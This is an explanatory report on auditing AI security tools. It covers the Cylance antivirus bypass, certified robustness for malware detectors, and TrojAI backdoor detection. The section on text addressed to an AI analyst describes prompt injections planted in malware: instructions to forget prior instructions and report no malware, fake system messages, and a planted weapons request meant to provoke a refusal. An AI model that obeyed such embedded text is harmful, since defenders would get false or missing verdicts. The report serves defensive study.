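The trial provides almost no information about how many weapons the scanners missed. To count them, the police would have had to search the people the scanners let through or send in testers with weapons, and the published results include neither. The 12 knives found could be all the knives that riders carried through the scanners or a small fraction of them.

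The Legal Aid Society's *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns* calls the trial "objectively a failure". The group has a point about the false alarms, but finding no guns is not evidence that the scanners cannot detect them. If one rider in 5,000 carries a gun, the chance that none of 2,749 riders has one is about 58%, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found nothing. ArcaMax reports that Mayor Eric Adams called the programme "very impressive" in late August, but he had no better grounds for his claim, because a scanner that missed every gun would have produced the same result.

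Riders could also refuse a search, and the police did not say how many did, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Someone with a gun has more reason than most to refuse, so the riders who were scanned were probably less likely to be armed than riders in general.

### Three hundred weapons

A better test would send people through the scanner with weapons and count how many it missed. Suppose that each weapon has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that the scanner catches all n of them is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without a miss is unlikely, so the run puts a limit on how large p can plausibly be. The usual limit, the 95% upper bound, is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

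(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testers need to carry about 300 weapons through without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 475 weapons in all, with no second miss, to bring it back to 1%.

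Even if someone could prove that the 12 knives found in the subway were the only ones carried past the scanners, the upper bound on the miss rate for knives would be 22%. (The rule of three gives 25% because it is a rough approximation for such a small sample.) The sample includes no guns, so the trial sets no upper bound on the miss rate for guns.

The 300 weapons also have to differ in ways that affect detection. Carrying the same pistol in the same pocket 300 times mostly repeats one trial, and a result for pistols does not apply to knives. The testers must fix the sensitivity beforehand and measure false alarms at the same setting, because a scanner that raised an alarm for everybody would detect all 300 weapons.

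The calculation also assumes that the test weapons are a random sample of those that people will carry later. This assumption fails when someone deliberately searches for what gets through. Suppose that one in 200 combinations of weapon and carrying position escapes detection. A random test with 300 weapons would still have a 22% chance of finding no miss, and the average miss rate would be only 0.5%. But for a person who tries combinations until one passes and then always uses it, the miss rate is close to 100%. Students can practise on a school scanner every morning with harmless metal objects without seeming odd. Software is even easier to search, because an attacker can run thousands of trials in private. Researchers found a weakness in Cylance, an AI antivirus product, by searching in this way.

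## Cylance: an AI antivirus with a bias that attackers could use

CylancePROTECT was among the first antivirus products to rely mainly on machine learning. On 18 July 2019, soon after BlackBerry bought the product's maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion, the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get known malware past CylancePROTECT.

The product converts each program file into about 7,000 numbers, and a neural network combines them into a score between −1000 (malicious) and +1000 (harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers bought a copy, reverse-engineered it and found that the network gave much higher scores to files containing text from one video game. When they attached such text to Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999, and the tool worked as before.

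Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that Mimikatz's score went from −799 to 998, which differs slightly from Skylight's figures. Skylight's −852 was for a copy in which it had changed one byte, which may explain the difference. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that had crippled hospitals in 2017, went from −1000 to 545.

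The signs of malice were still in these files, but the favourable text outweighed them. This kind of weakness is older than AI antivirus. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), researchers beat spam filters over twenty years ago by adding a few words typical of legitimate email, and many current malware detectors still, in effect, add up the evidence for and against a file.

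Cylance had made exceptions for certain families of harmless programs, including this game, to avoid false alarms. Skylight chose the game, guessing that the network might have learned to favour the same programs. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that the bias was "there for a reason", because games had been setting off false alarms.

### From 50% to 100%

The published success rates differ widely, but most are compatible. Skylight first tried the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, and all ten got through. It then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice puts the success rate for these at about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* at over 83%. Both figures are consistent with 321 or 322 files getting through. With more of the same text, Skylight raised the rate to 88.54%, or 340 files.

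CERT/CC's public vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives "approximately 85%", probably by rounding the lower figure. Ten successes out of ten are also consistent with that rate, because if 84% of malware gets through, ten files in a row will do so about 17% of the time.

Cylance reported a success rate of only 50% in its internal tests. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the margin of error for 384 files is about four percentage points. The note does not specify which files Cylance used or which of the product's other defences were active. BlackBerry (2019) said that the method was not universal and bypassed only one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". However, Skylight had also run altered malware on machines with CylancePROTECT installed, and the product did not stop it. The product's settings may have mattered.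 Integris, an IT services firm, reported that Cylance advised customers to switch on memory protection and script control, which suggests that some were running the product without them.

Even at the lower rate of 50%, an attacker with five different malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the five outcomes were independent. CERT/CC concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

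### Average accuracy and the worst case

Vice reports that Cylance had earlier commissioned a test from SE Labs, an independent testing firm, in which a 2015 version of its software detected malicious programs that did not appear until 2016 and 2018. But malware writers ordinarily have no reason to include text from a particular game, so the bias would hardly ever cause a miss in such a test. It could even improve the results by preventing false alarms on a popular program.

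The test measured a different quantity from the one Skylight attacked. For a malicious file x, let A(x) be the set of all files that an attacker could make from x without spoiling its harmful function, including x itself. Then:

- the average detection rate is the share of malicious files x that the detector blocks;
- the worst-case detection rate is the share of malicious files x for which the detector blocks every file in A(x).

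The worst-case rate can be far lower than the average rate but cannot exceed it, because x belongs to A(x). In Skylight's sample, at least 340 of the 384 files had a version that passed, so the worst-case rate for that sample was at most 11.5%, however many of the unaltered files the product blocked. It may have been lower, since some other change might have got the remaining 44 through.

Tests on ordinary files cannot measure the worst-case detection rate. Attack trials can only put an upper bound on it, which drops with each successful attack and stays the same when an attack fails. A robustness certificate can guarantee a minimum rate.

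Skylight found the fault by inspecting the model. Its researchers saw from how the product computed its score that text was influential and easy to change, and the exceptions suggested which harmless program to try. Cylance's engineers already had all this information. An auditor with access to their records could have asked how they had dealt with false alarms on games, and then checked whether malware could benefit from the same treatment.

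A tester without access to the model could also have found the bias by adding content from popular harmless programs to malware that the product blocked, then scanning the result. But a tester who left out games might have missed it. CERT/CC advises developers to test their models with public toolkits that generate such attacks.

### The repair

Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files during training and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry announced three changes. The software that reads files would now detect tampering with features, the model would detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and BlackBerry had removed the features most open to manipulation.

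Ashkenazy doubted that retraining could be simple. If the bias was preventing false alarms on games, removing it would bring those alarms back unless the model learned another way to recognise games, which an attacker might also be able to imitate. CERT/CC went further, writing that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on successful attacks against similar neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars, but admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder. Herzog and colleagues cite attacks that fooled detectors for PDF documents, executable programs and Android apps by adding content, so CERT/CC's objection looks sound.

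BlackBerry asked SE Labs to test the repaired product. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reports that SE Labs altered widespread malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the product caught every variation. This is good evidence that the repair stopped the published attack on the version tested, but weaker evidence about other attacks. The announcement does not give the number of variations, so we cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the evasion rate. It also gives no false alarm rate, although Ashkenazy had predicted that a repair would increase false alarms.

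A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart AV, and that text from many other games worked just as well as the original text. It could not check the enterprise edition. The two announcements are compatible because SE Labs had tested the enterprise edition, CylancePROTECT.

Another approach is to design the model so that adding content can never lower a file's malware score. Earlier detectors of this type performed worse in ordinary use, because nothing in a file could count as evidence that it was harmless. Herzog and colleagues note that one lost about 13% of its detection rate. CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* had suggested that accuracy and resistance to deception may be "fundamentally at odds". The new design by Herzog and colleagues, for Android apps, weakens that case, because it matched the best detectors in ordinary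 use and none of five families of attack evaded it. But these attacks only added content, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises parts of the malware.

### Was it working as intended?

Cylance's engineering specification is not public. If it set detection and false alarm rates for ordinary files, the product may well have met them, partly because of the bias. Ashkenazy told Integris that Skylight did not report the problem to Cylance before publication because it considered it "a passive bypass" rather than "a software vulnerability". The code ran as its programmers had written it. BlackBerry nevertheless called the problem a vulnerability and said that it led the model to "an incorrect conclusion", so the company evidently expected more of the model than good average rates.

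The product did worse when judged against its advertising. Cylance claimed that its engine could detect malicious files two years before the files existed, and the first SE Labs test gives that some support. But a customer who read that claim would surely expect the product to stop malware that was already famous, and it let WannaCry through once someone had added harmless text to the file. By the standard the FTC applied to Evolv, a test on unaltered files would be weak evidence for a claim about files that attackers can alter.

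Neither of the EU laws described earlier existed in 2019. If the Cyber Resilience Act had applied, whether the antivirus complied with its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could have depended on the date of sale, because Cylance learned of this weakness on 18 July.

### Text addressed to an AI analyst

Some defenders now also give suspicious files to a large language model, which explains what the code does or decides whether it is malicious. Malware authors have responded by adding sentences addressed to the model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model is only supposed to examine. As in the Cylance case, the added text does nothing when the program runs, but here it does not have to resemble a harmless program, because it works if the model treats it as an instruction.

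Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author had named it Skynet, and it seemed half finished. It contained a passage telling an AI model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. The passage failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the model in a test of the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and reported the attempted prompt injection.

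Later attempts have worked better. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security company Cisco, traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The earliest family, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, has a comment describing it as only a prime number generator. At least four actors copied that comment word for word into nine other scripts.

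State-linked groups have also used this technique. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Mac malware that the research group SentinelLabs attributed to North Korea. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as memory errors and full disks, intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, documents a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers included a comment requesting help with building a nuclear weapon, so that a model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET does not report whether this worked on the target's defences.

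These last two attacks only need the model to give no verdict, rather than a false verdict of "harmless". The result then depends on how the rest of the product handles a file that the model refuses to read. If the product holds the file for a human analyst, the attacker gains a delay at most, but if it lets the file through, the refusal has the same effect as a "harmless" verdict. An auditor therefore has to test the whole product, and should repeat each trial because a language model can respond differently to the same file each time.

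Fetterman points out that such text must be readable to work, so defenders can always detect it. This gives them an advantage that Cylance lacked, because a program that tells an AI to ignore its instructions is suspicious in itself, while strings from a game are not. Fetterman also recommends treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as instruction. This is harder to do because, as ESET notes, current language models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

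### A certificate with a date on it

If an auditor had certified CylancePROTECT on 17 July 2019 as resistant to all known attacks, the certificate would have been out of date the next day, even though the product had not changed, because Skylight had published a new attack. On 21 July, Cylance was also replacing the model that the auditor had certified. The SE Labs result of 6 September stayed accurate for longer, but a customer who assumed it covered the home edition would have been wrong within a day. Check Point's result is just as specific, since it concerns two OpenAI models from April 2025 and one clumsily worded passage.

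Providers cannot avoid this by leaving a certified model unchanged. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 450,000 new malware samples a day. Detectors quickly lose accuracy unless their makers update them. According to Ashkenazy, one of Cylance's selling points had been that a model would not need retraining for a couple of years. Permeh said that the company retrained about every six months. After the incident, BlackBerry described its models as "living models".

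An update can also undo part of an earlier test result while the average improves. Suppose that the old model catches 9,000 of 10,000 malicious files and the new one catches 9,200. The new model may have gained 500 files and lost 300, and the average shows only the difference:

change in detection rate = share gained − share lost = 5% − 3% = 2%

Ghiani and colleagues tested several Android malware detectors and found that, after an update, a detector could miss up to 3–6% of the malware it had caught before. Penalising these new misses during training cut them by up to half. An auditor can find them with little effort by keeping the old test files and running the new model on them.

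Resistance to attack takes more work to recheck. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, showed that a new image classifier can be more robust on average than its predecessor and still be fooled by attacks on particular images for which the predecessor resisted attack. They measured this by searching for new attacks against each model. Replaying the old attacks would not have been enough, because an attacker will look for attacks that work on the new model.

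A certificate should therefore list the edition, the exact model (identified by its hash, for example), the threshold, the attacks tried and the date. It should also list the changes that end its validity. But requiring a full retest before releasing every update would be too strict. Cylance began to deploy its repair within three days, and BlackBerry announced the SE Labs result 47 days after that. Waiting for that result would have left customers exposed in the meantime. A more sensible rule would let a provider release an urgent repair once the new model has passed tests on the stored files and the known attacks, but suspend the certificate's claim about resistance to attack until a tester has searched the new model for weaknesses.

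## Malware detectors that give a proof with each decision

A robustness certificate, computed for one particular file, can prove that a detector would catch every version of that file with small changes, which a run of failed attacks cannot prove. For large models, the usual way to obtain a certificate is randomized smoothing, which researchers developed for images and later adapted to program files.

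### Noisy copies and a majority answer

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier, called the base model. It makes many copies of an image, adds a random number to every pixel of each copy, runs the base model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, which is itself a classifier, called the smoothed model.

The random noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image will look much like those of the original. So if the base model gave the same answer for 99% of the original's copies, a slight alteration cannot push that share below half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large the alteration can be when the noise follows a normal distribution:

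R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the certified radius. The guarantee covers every alteration smaller than R, where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p_A is the probability that the base model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326.

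With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift a thousand pixels by about 3% each.

The proof is based on the worst base model consistent with the observed probabilities. With two possible answers, an alteration of size d can reduce the share of copies that get the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), but no lower. In the example, this lower bound is 63% at d = 1 and 50% at d = 1.16. Some base model does behave this badly, so these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The proof requires no assumptions about how the base model works, so it applies to a network of any size, and an auditor can compute the radius with only black-box access to the base model.

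Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated probability. By the rule of three, used earlier for the weapons scanner, if 1,000 copies all give the same answer, p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which limits R to about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. A larger radius takes more computing time because it requires more copies. A radius of 2 would take about 95,000, all giving the same answer.

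It also lowers accuracy, because more noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A radius of 3 required more noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

### Deleting bytes instead of adding noise

This kind of noise makes little sense for a program file, where a byte may be part of an instruction rather than a quantity to which 0.3 can be added. Attackers also insert bytes, which shifts everything after them. Edit distance is a more suitable measure. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors against all three kinds of edit by deleting bytes at random.

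RS-Del deletes each byte independently with probability p_del, runs the detector on what is left, and repeats this many times. Suppose that a share μ of the original file's copies come out as malicious, and that an attacker then substitutes r bytes. The chance that random deletion removes all r of them is p_del^r, and a copy that has lost them all could equally have come from the original file. At most a share 1 − μ of the original's copies give the wrong answer, so at least p_del^r − (1 − μ) of the altered file's copies still come out as malicious. The verdict stands as long as this share does not fall below the threshold ν, which is normally one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

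r* = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del, rounded down

The same formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. If RS-Del deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 99% of the copies are classified as malicious, then r* is log 0.51 / log 0.995 = 134.3, so no attacker can change the verdict with 134 edits or fewer. The guaranteed share of malicious classifications is 50.1% at 134 edits and 49.8% at 135. Even if every copy were classified as malicious, the radius would be only 138 bytes.

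Huang and colleagues tested this on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They trained it on files with bytes already missing, because an ordinary model does poorly on such fragments. On Sleipnir2, a set of Windows programs from public sources, the results were:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 98.9% | No certificate |
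| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

One detector still classified 96.5% of files correctly when 99.5% of each file was deleted. At that deletion rate, it classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Each certificate took around 1,000 runs of the model, whereas trying every possible alteration would have taken more than 10^308. The method did worse on VTFeed, a set of files from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

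A radius of 128 bytes is useful against some attacks. Many analysts use YARA rules, which recognise malware by short patterns. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of these rules on a sample of VTFeed and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore avoid most of those matches with fewer edits than RS-Del can withstand.

A provider can enlarge the radius for malicious files by lowering the threshold. Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of 582 bytes this way without losing accuracy. By the formula, this means blocking a file once about 5% of its copies are classified as malicious. A "harmless" verdict then requires about 95% of the copies to be classified as harmless, and its radius can hardly exceed 10 bytes. This trade-off is sensible for a product that blocks malware, since few attackers want to get a harmless file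 blocked.

### A hundred bytes against a megabyte

The main weakness of RS-Del is that attackers can add far more than 138 bytes, as they did with the game text that fooled Cylance. Deleting more bytes does not solve this, because it leaves the detector less of the file to judge. With a threshold of one half and a deletion rate of p_del, the largest possible radius is about 0.69/(1 − p_del), and a file of L bytes has on average L × (1 − p_del) bytes left. The product of the two is 0.69 × L at any deletion rate, so doubling the radius halves the number of bytes left. For a file of 250,000 bytes, a radius of 138 leaves about 1,250 bytes on average, and a radius of one megabyte would leave less than one.

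An attack outside the certified radius may still fail. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate against four of them. Results for intrusion detection also suggest that certificates understate how well a detector resists attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that resistance to attacks developed against another model exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the resistance figure excludes inputs the detector misclassified before any attack.

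Another method divides the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes the majority result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, 2024) uses this method to certify files against inserted blocks. Suppose a file has 20 chunks of 32,768 bytes, and 15 are classified as malicious. If the inserted content stays in separate chunks, an attacker can add nine harmless-looking chunks, almost 300,000 bytes, and the file will still be classified as malicious by 15 to 14. This guarantee needs no random sampling and covers far larger insertions than RS-Del's does. But adding 11 such chunks would get the file classified as harmless, and attackers can usually make a file that much larger.

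Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared these detectors with ordinary ones in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files and scored them on accuracy, accuracy on newer files, resistance to attack and speed. The attacks included inserting megabytes of data from harmless programs. The best detector overall was a set of decision trees without a certificate, and the methods based on random alterations, including RS-Del, ranked worst.

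Speed was the main reason. Judging by the benchmark's speed scores, one neural network, BBDnn, took about 0.02 seconds per file without RS-Del and about 3 seconds with RS-Del at 100 runs per file. Ponte and colleagues estimate that computing certified accuracy would take about 4,000 runs per file, which would take roughly two minutes at the same rate. Without the speed score, BBDnn with RS-Del would rise from 22nd place to 4th.

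However, RS-Del reduced BBDnn's score for resistance to attack from 0.79 to 0.61. Ponte and colleagues suggest that when an attacker inserts large parts of harmless programs, many of the random fragments contain mostly harmless code, which changes the majority vote. The true figure may be lower still, because the researchers tested RS-Del with files made to fool other detectors. Attacking the certified models directly would have taken too much computing time.

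This ranking also depends on which attacks the testers chose. The winning model comes from the EMBER series, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* described another model in that series as easy to evade. A certificate has the advantage that, within its small radius, it does not depend on the choice of attacks.

Recent research has mostly improved certificates in other ways. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with input length and report that the median number of inputs a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. If a text has 200 positions and each could hold any of 50,000 tokens, each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only about four more edits. They tested the method on text, not malware.

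*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) randomly alters a file's extracted features instead of its bytes. This suits detectors like the EMBER models, but a limit on feature changes is harder to relate to an attacker's actions, because appending one block of text can change many features at once.

The guarantee of the Android detector by Herzog and colleagues has no size limit, but it covers only additions.

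### Certified and wrong

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If 99% of the copies of a malicious file are classified as harmless, RS-Del certifies the "harmless" verdict for 134 bytes, just as it would a correct one. A detector that called every file harmless would always get the largest possible radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only decisions that are both correct and certified. Measuring it requires labelled files, so it can't show whether the decision on a new, unlabelled file on a customer's computer is correct.

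Stability can even force an error. Suppose a harmless program downloads updates from its maker's address, and a malicious copy differs only in the 20 bytes of that address. If the detector certifies that its verdict on one program holds for any change of up to 134 bytes, it must give the other the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

The proof also holds for a poisoned base model. If the poisoning trained the model to treat a certain attacker's files as harmless, the smoothed detector may certify that verdict. Anyone who can replace the model, choose the random numbers or change the code that counts the answers can make the product report any radius. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence of which model and code ran, such as a signed statement from secure hardware.

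Within these limits, a certificate can help explain a single decision. Suppose a malicious file got through, and the detector certified its "harmless" verdict for up to 134 byte edits. The detector would have given the same verdict on every file within 134 edits of this one, so the attacker did not make it from a blocked file with that few edits. The attacker may have made more edits, or the detector may have misjudged the malware from the start. A provider that has lowered the threshold to protect malicious verdicts loses most of this evidence, because its "harmless" verdicts are certified for at most 10 byte edits.

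### Proving things about the network itself

In formal verification, which needs no random copies, the tester supplies the network's weights, a set of inputs and a required result, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set gives that result. The verifier usually works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that each neuron's output must lie within. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier uses these ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the final score. If the required result is "malware", the proof is complete when the lowest score in that range is above the detection threshold. If the ranges are too wide to prove the result, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries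 again.

The result is a proof about the original network, with no sampling error, but producing it requires white-box access. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the values that neurons pass on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 tasks for an image classifier with 138 million weights.

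It also solved all 150 tasks for three malware classifiers with between 102,000 and 1.5 million weights. It proved the required property in 121 cases and found an input that violated the property in the other 29. A deliberately simple verifier solved 149 of the same tasks, so networks of this size are no longer very hard to verify.

Network size is only part of what makes verification difficult. In a traffic sign benchmark with networks of at most 1.8 million weights, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, although the winning verifier disproved 36. Another benchmark drew on 60,000 tasks for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, and 5% of those tasks were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

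Verifiers also contain bugs. The one that finished fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. An auditor can easily check a claim that a property fails by running the network on the counterexample, but a claim that the property holds is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check. Until then, an auditor should run at least two independent verifiers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real software rounds numbers, so their results can differ when a score is very close to the threshold.

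Language models are much harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. For 40% of samples, it certified that the next word would stay the same if the numbers that represent the text inside the model changed by at most 0.002. The method relied on a safety margin chosen by experiment, so this falls short of a strict proof.

Proving something about every possible text is even harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier with only black-box access may, in the worst case, need about as many queries as there are possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. A provider that uses a language model to analyse suspicious files cannot currently prove that no hidden instruction will mislead the model.

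### What a regulator could ask for

It would be unreasonable to require a certificate for every decision. At two minutes per file, the product would be unusable on most computers, and the rule would exclude the detector that did best in EXE-Bench. But a regulator could reasonably require certificates in testing before sale when a provider claims that its detector is certified or provably robust. Testing 1,000 files with 4,000 runs each would take about 33 hours on one computer at the speed of the RS-Del version of BBDnn. The provider should then have to publish:

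- the kinds of change that the guarantee covers and the radius in bytes;
- the share of malicious test files that the detector both blocks and certifies at that radius;
- the false alarm rate at the same threshold;
- the number of runs per file and the probability that a certificate is wrong;
- the hash of the model and the version of the software that ran it.

This would fit Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which sets no figures. It would also suit the FTC's approach to advertising, because "provably robust" would mislead most buyers if the proof covered only 137 bytes.

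A regulator could require formal verification for small networks with clearly stated rules. For example, it might require proof that an intrusion detector never lowers its alarm score when failed logins from one address increase and nothing else changes. There is a precedent in aviation, where certification authorities expect rigorous evidence for safety-critical functions. For this reason, Collins Aerospace submitted networks for predicting when aircraft parts will wear out to a competition for neural network verifiers. Those networks have up to 262,000 weights, and seven verifiers solved all 62 tasks.

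A provider would still need to run attack trials with large insertions, whichever kind of proof its detector gives. Those trials should include content from popular harmless programs, in amounts well above the certified radius, unless the detector's design guarantees that added content cannot lower a malware score.

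## TrojAI: searching finished models for hidden backdoors

A poisoned model can still have a valid robustness certificate, so an auditor who suspects a backdoor needs another way to look for it. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began paying several teams to develop one through its TrojAI programme. Organisations that buy a model or download one from a public repository often know little about how it was trained. The teams therefore had to determine whether a finished model contained a backdoor with little knowledge of its training. Tracing a backdoor to the training data that introduced it was largely outside the programme.

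### Models with known answers

To score a backdoor detector, testers need to know already which models have backdoors, so NIST and its partners trained their own. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. The programme ran in rounds, most of which covered only one kind of model each.

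In a typical round, the testers published one set of models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. They withheld a second set for the official test. Teams submitted their detectors as software, NIST ran it on its own machines without an internet connection, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Withholding the test models kept researchers from examining them by hand, which would have made the scores partly a measure of the researchers' skill. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so most rounds also had a third set, which the testers used to check whether a team had just adapted its detector to the official test.

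The testers tried to make every model accurate and fairly resistant to evasion, so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as backdoors. During training, they often added the trigger to images it was not meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the backdoor would respond only in the intended circumstances. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

### Scoring the detectors

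A TrojAI detector gives each model a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a backdoor. At first the leaderboard ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty for giving a clean model a score of 0.99 is twice the penalty for 0.9, and the penalty for a score of 1 is infinite. Teams learned to limit how close their scores came to 0 or 1, which improved their ranking without helping them find more backdoors.

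The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If three models with backdoors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model with the backdoor scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

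The metric depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every backdoored model 0.02 and every clean one 0.01 would get a perfect 1, but an auditor with a single model to judge would not know where to set the threshold.

ROC-AUC also doesn't account for how rare backdoors are. As with malware, if few models have a backdoor, most alarms can be false even when the detector's ROC-AUC is high. The real proportion of models with backdoors is unknown. Reese and colleagues report that trials of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

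### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's weights and never runs the model. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect models of the same kind, some clean and some with backdoors, and label them.
2. Reduce each model to a list of features, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, and the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
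3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups by these features.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

One team explained why a backdoor that sends every triggered input to a single class leaves a trace in the model's weights. In the last layer of a typical classifier, each class has its own row of weights, and the classifier picks the class with the strongest response. The attacker's chosen class has to respond to its own normal features and to anything that carries the trigger, so its row accumulates unusually large positive weights. For example, if nine rows each sum to between 1 and 2 and the tenth sums to 6, the tenth class is suspicious.

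*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler method, which applies a linear classifier to a model's weights and requires no knowledge of the trigger. One obstacle is that swapping two neurons along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so the 500th weight in one model may have nothing to do with the 500th in another. Sorting the weights helps, and according to Reese and colleagues it raised the ROC-AUC for one set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. In one TrojAI round, however, sorting lowered the score for one type of network from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models had started from the same weights and their positions already matched.

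Weight analysis is fast. One team's software checked all the PDF malware detectors in a round in about ten minutes. But weight analysis produces only a score, with no trigger that the auditor could show to the provider. It also works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes.

### Trigger inversion

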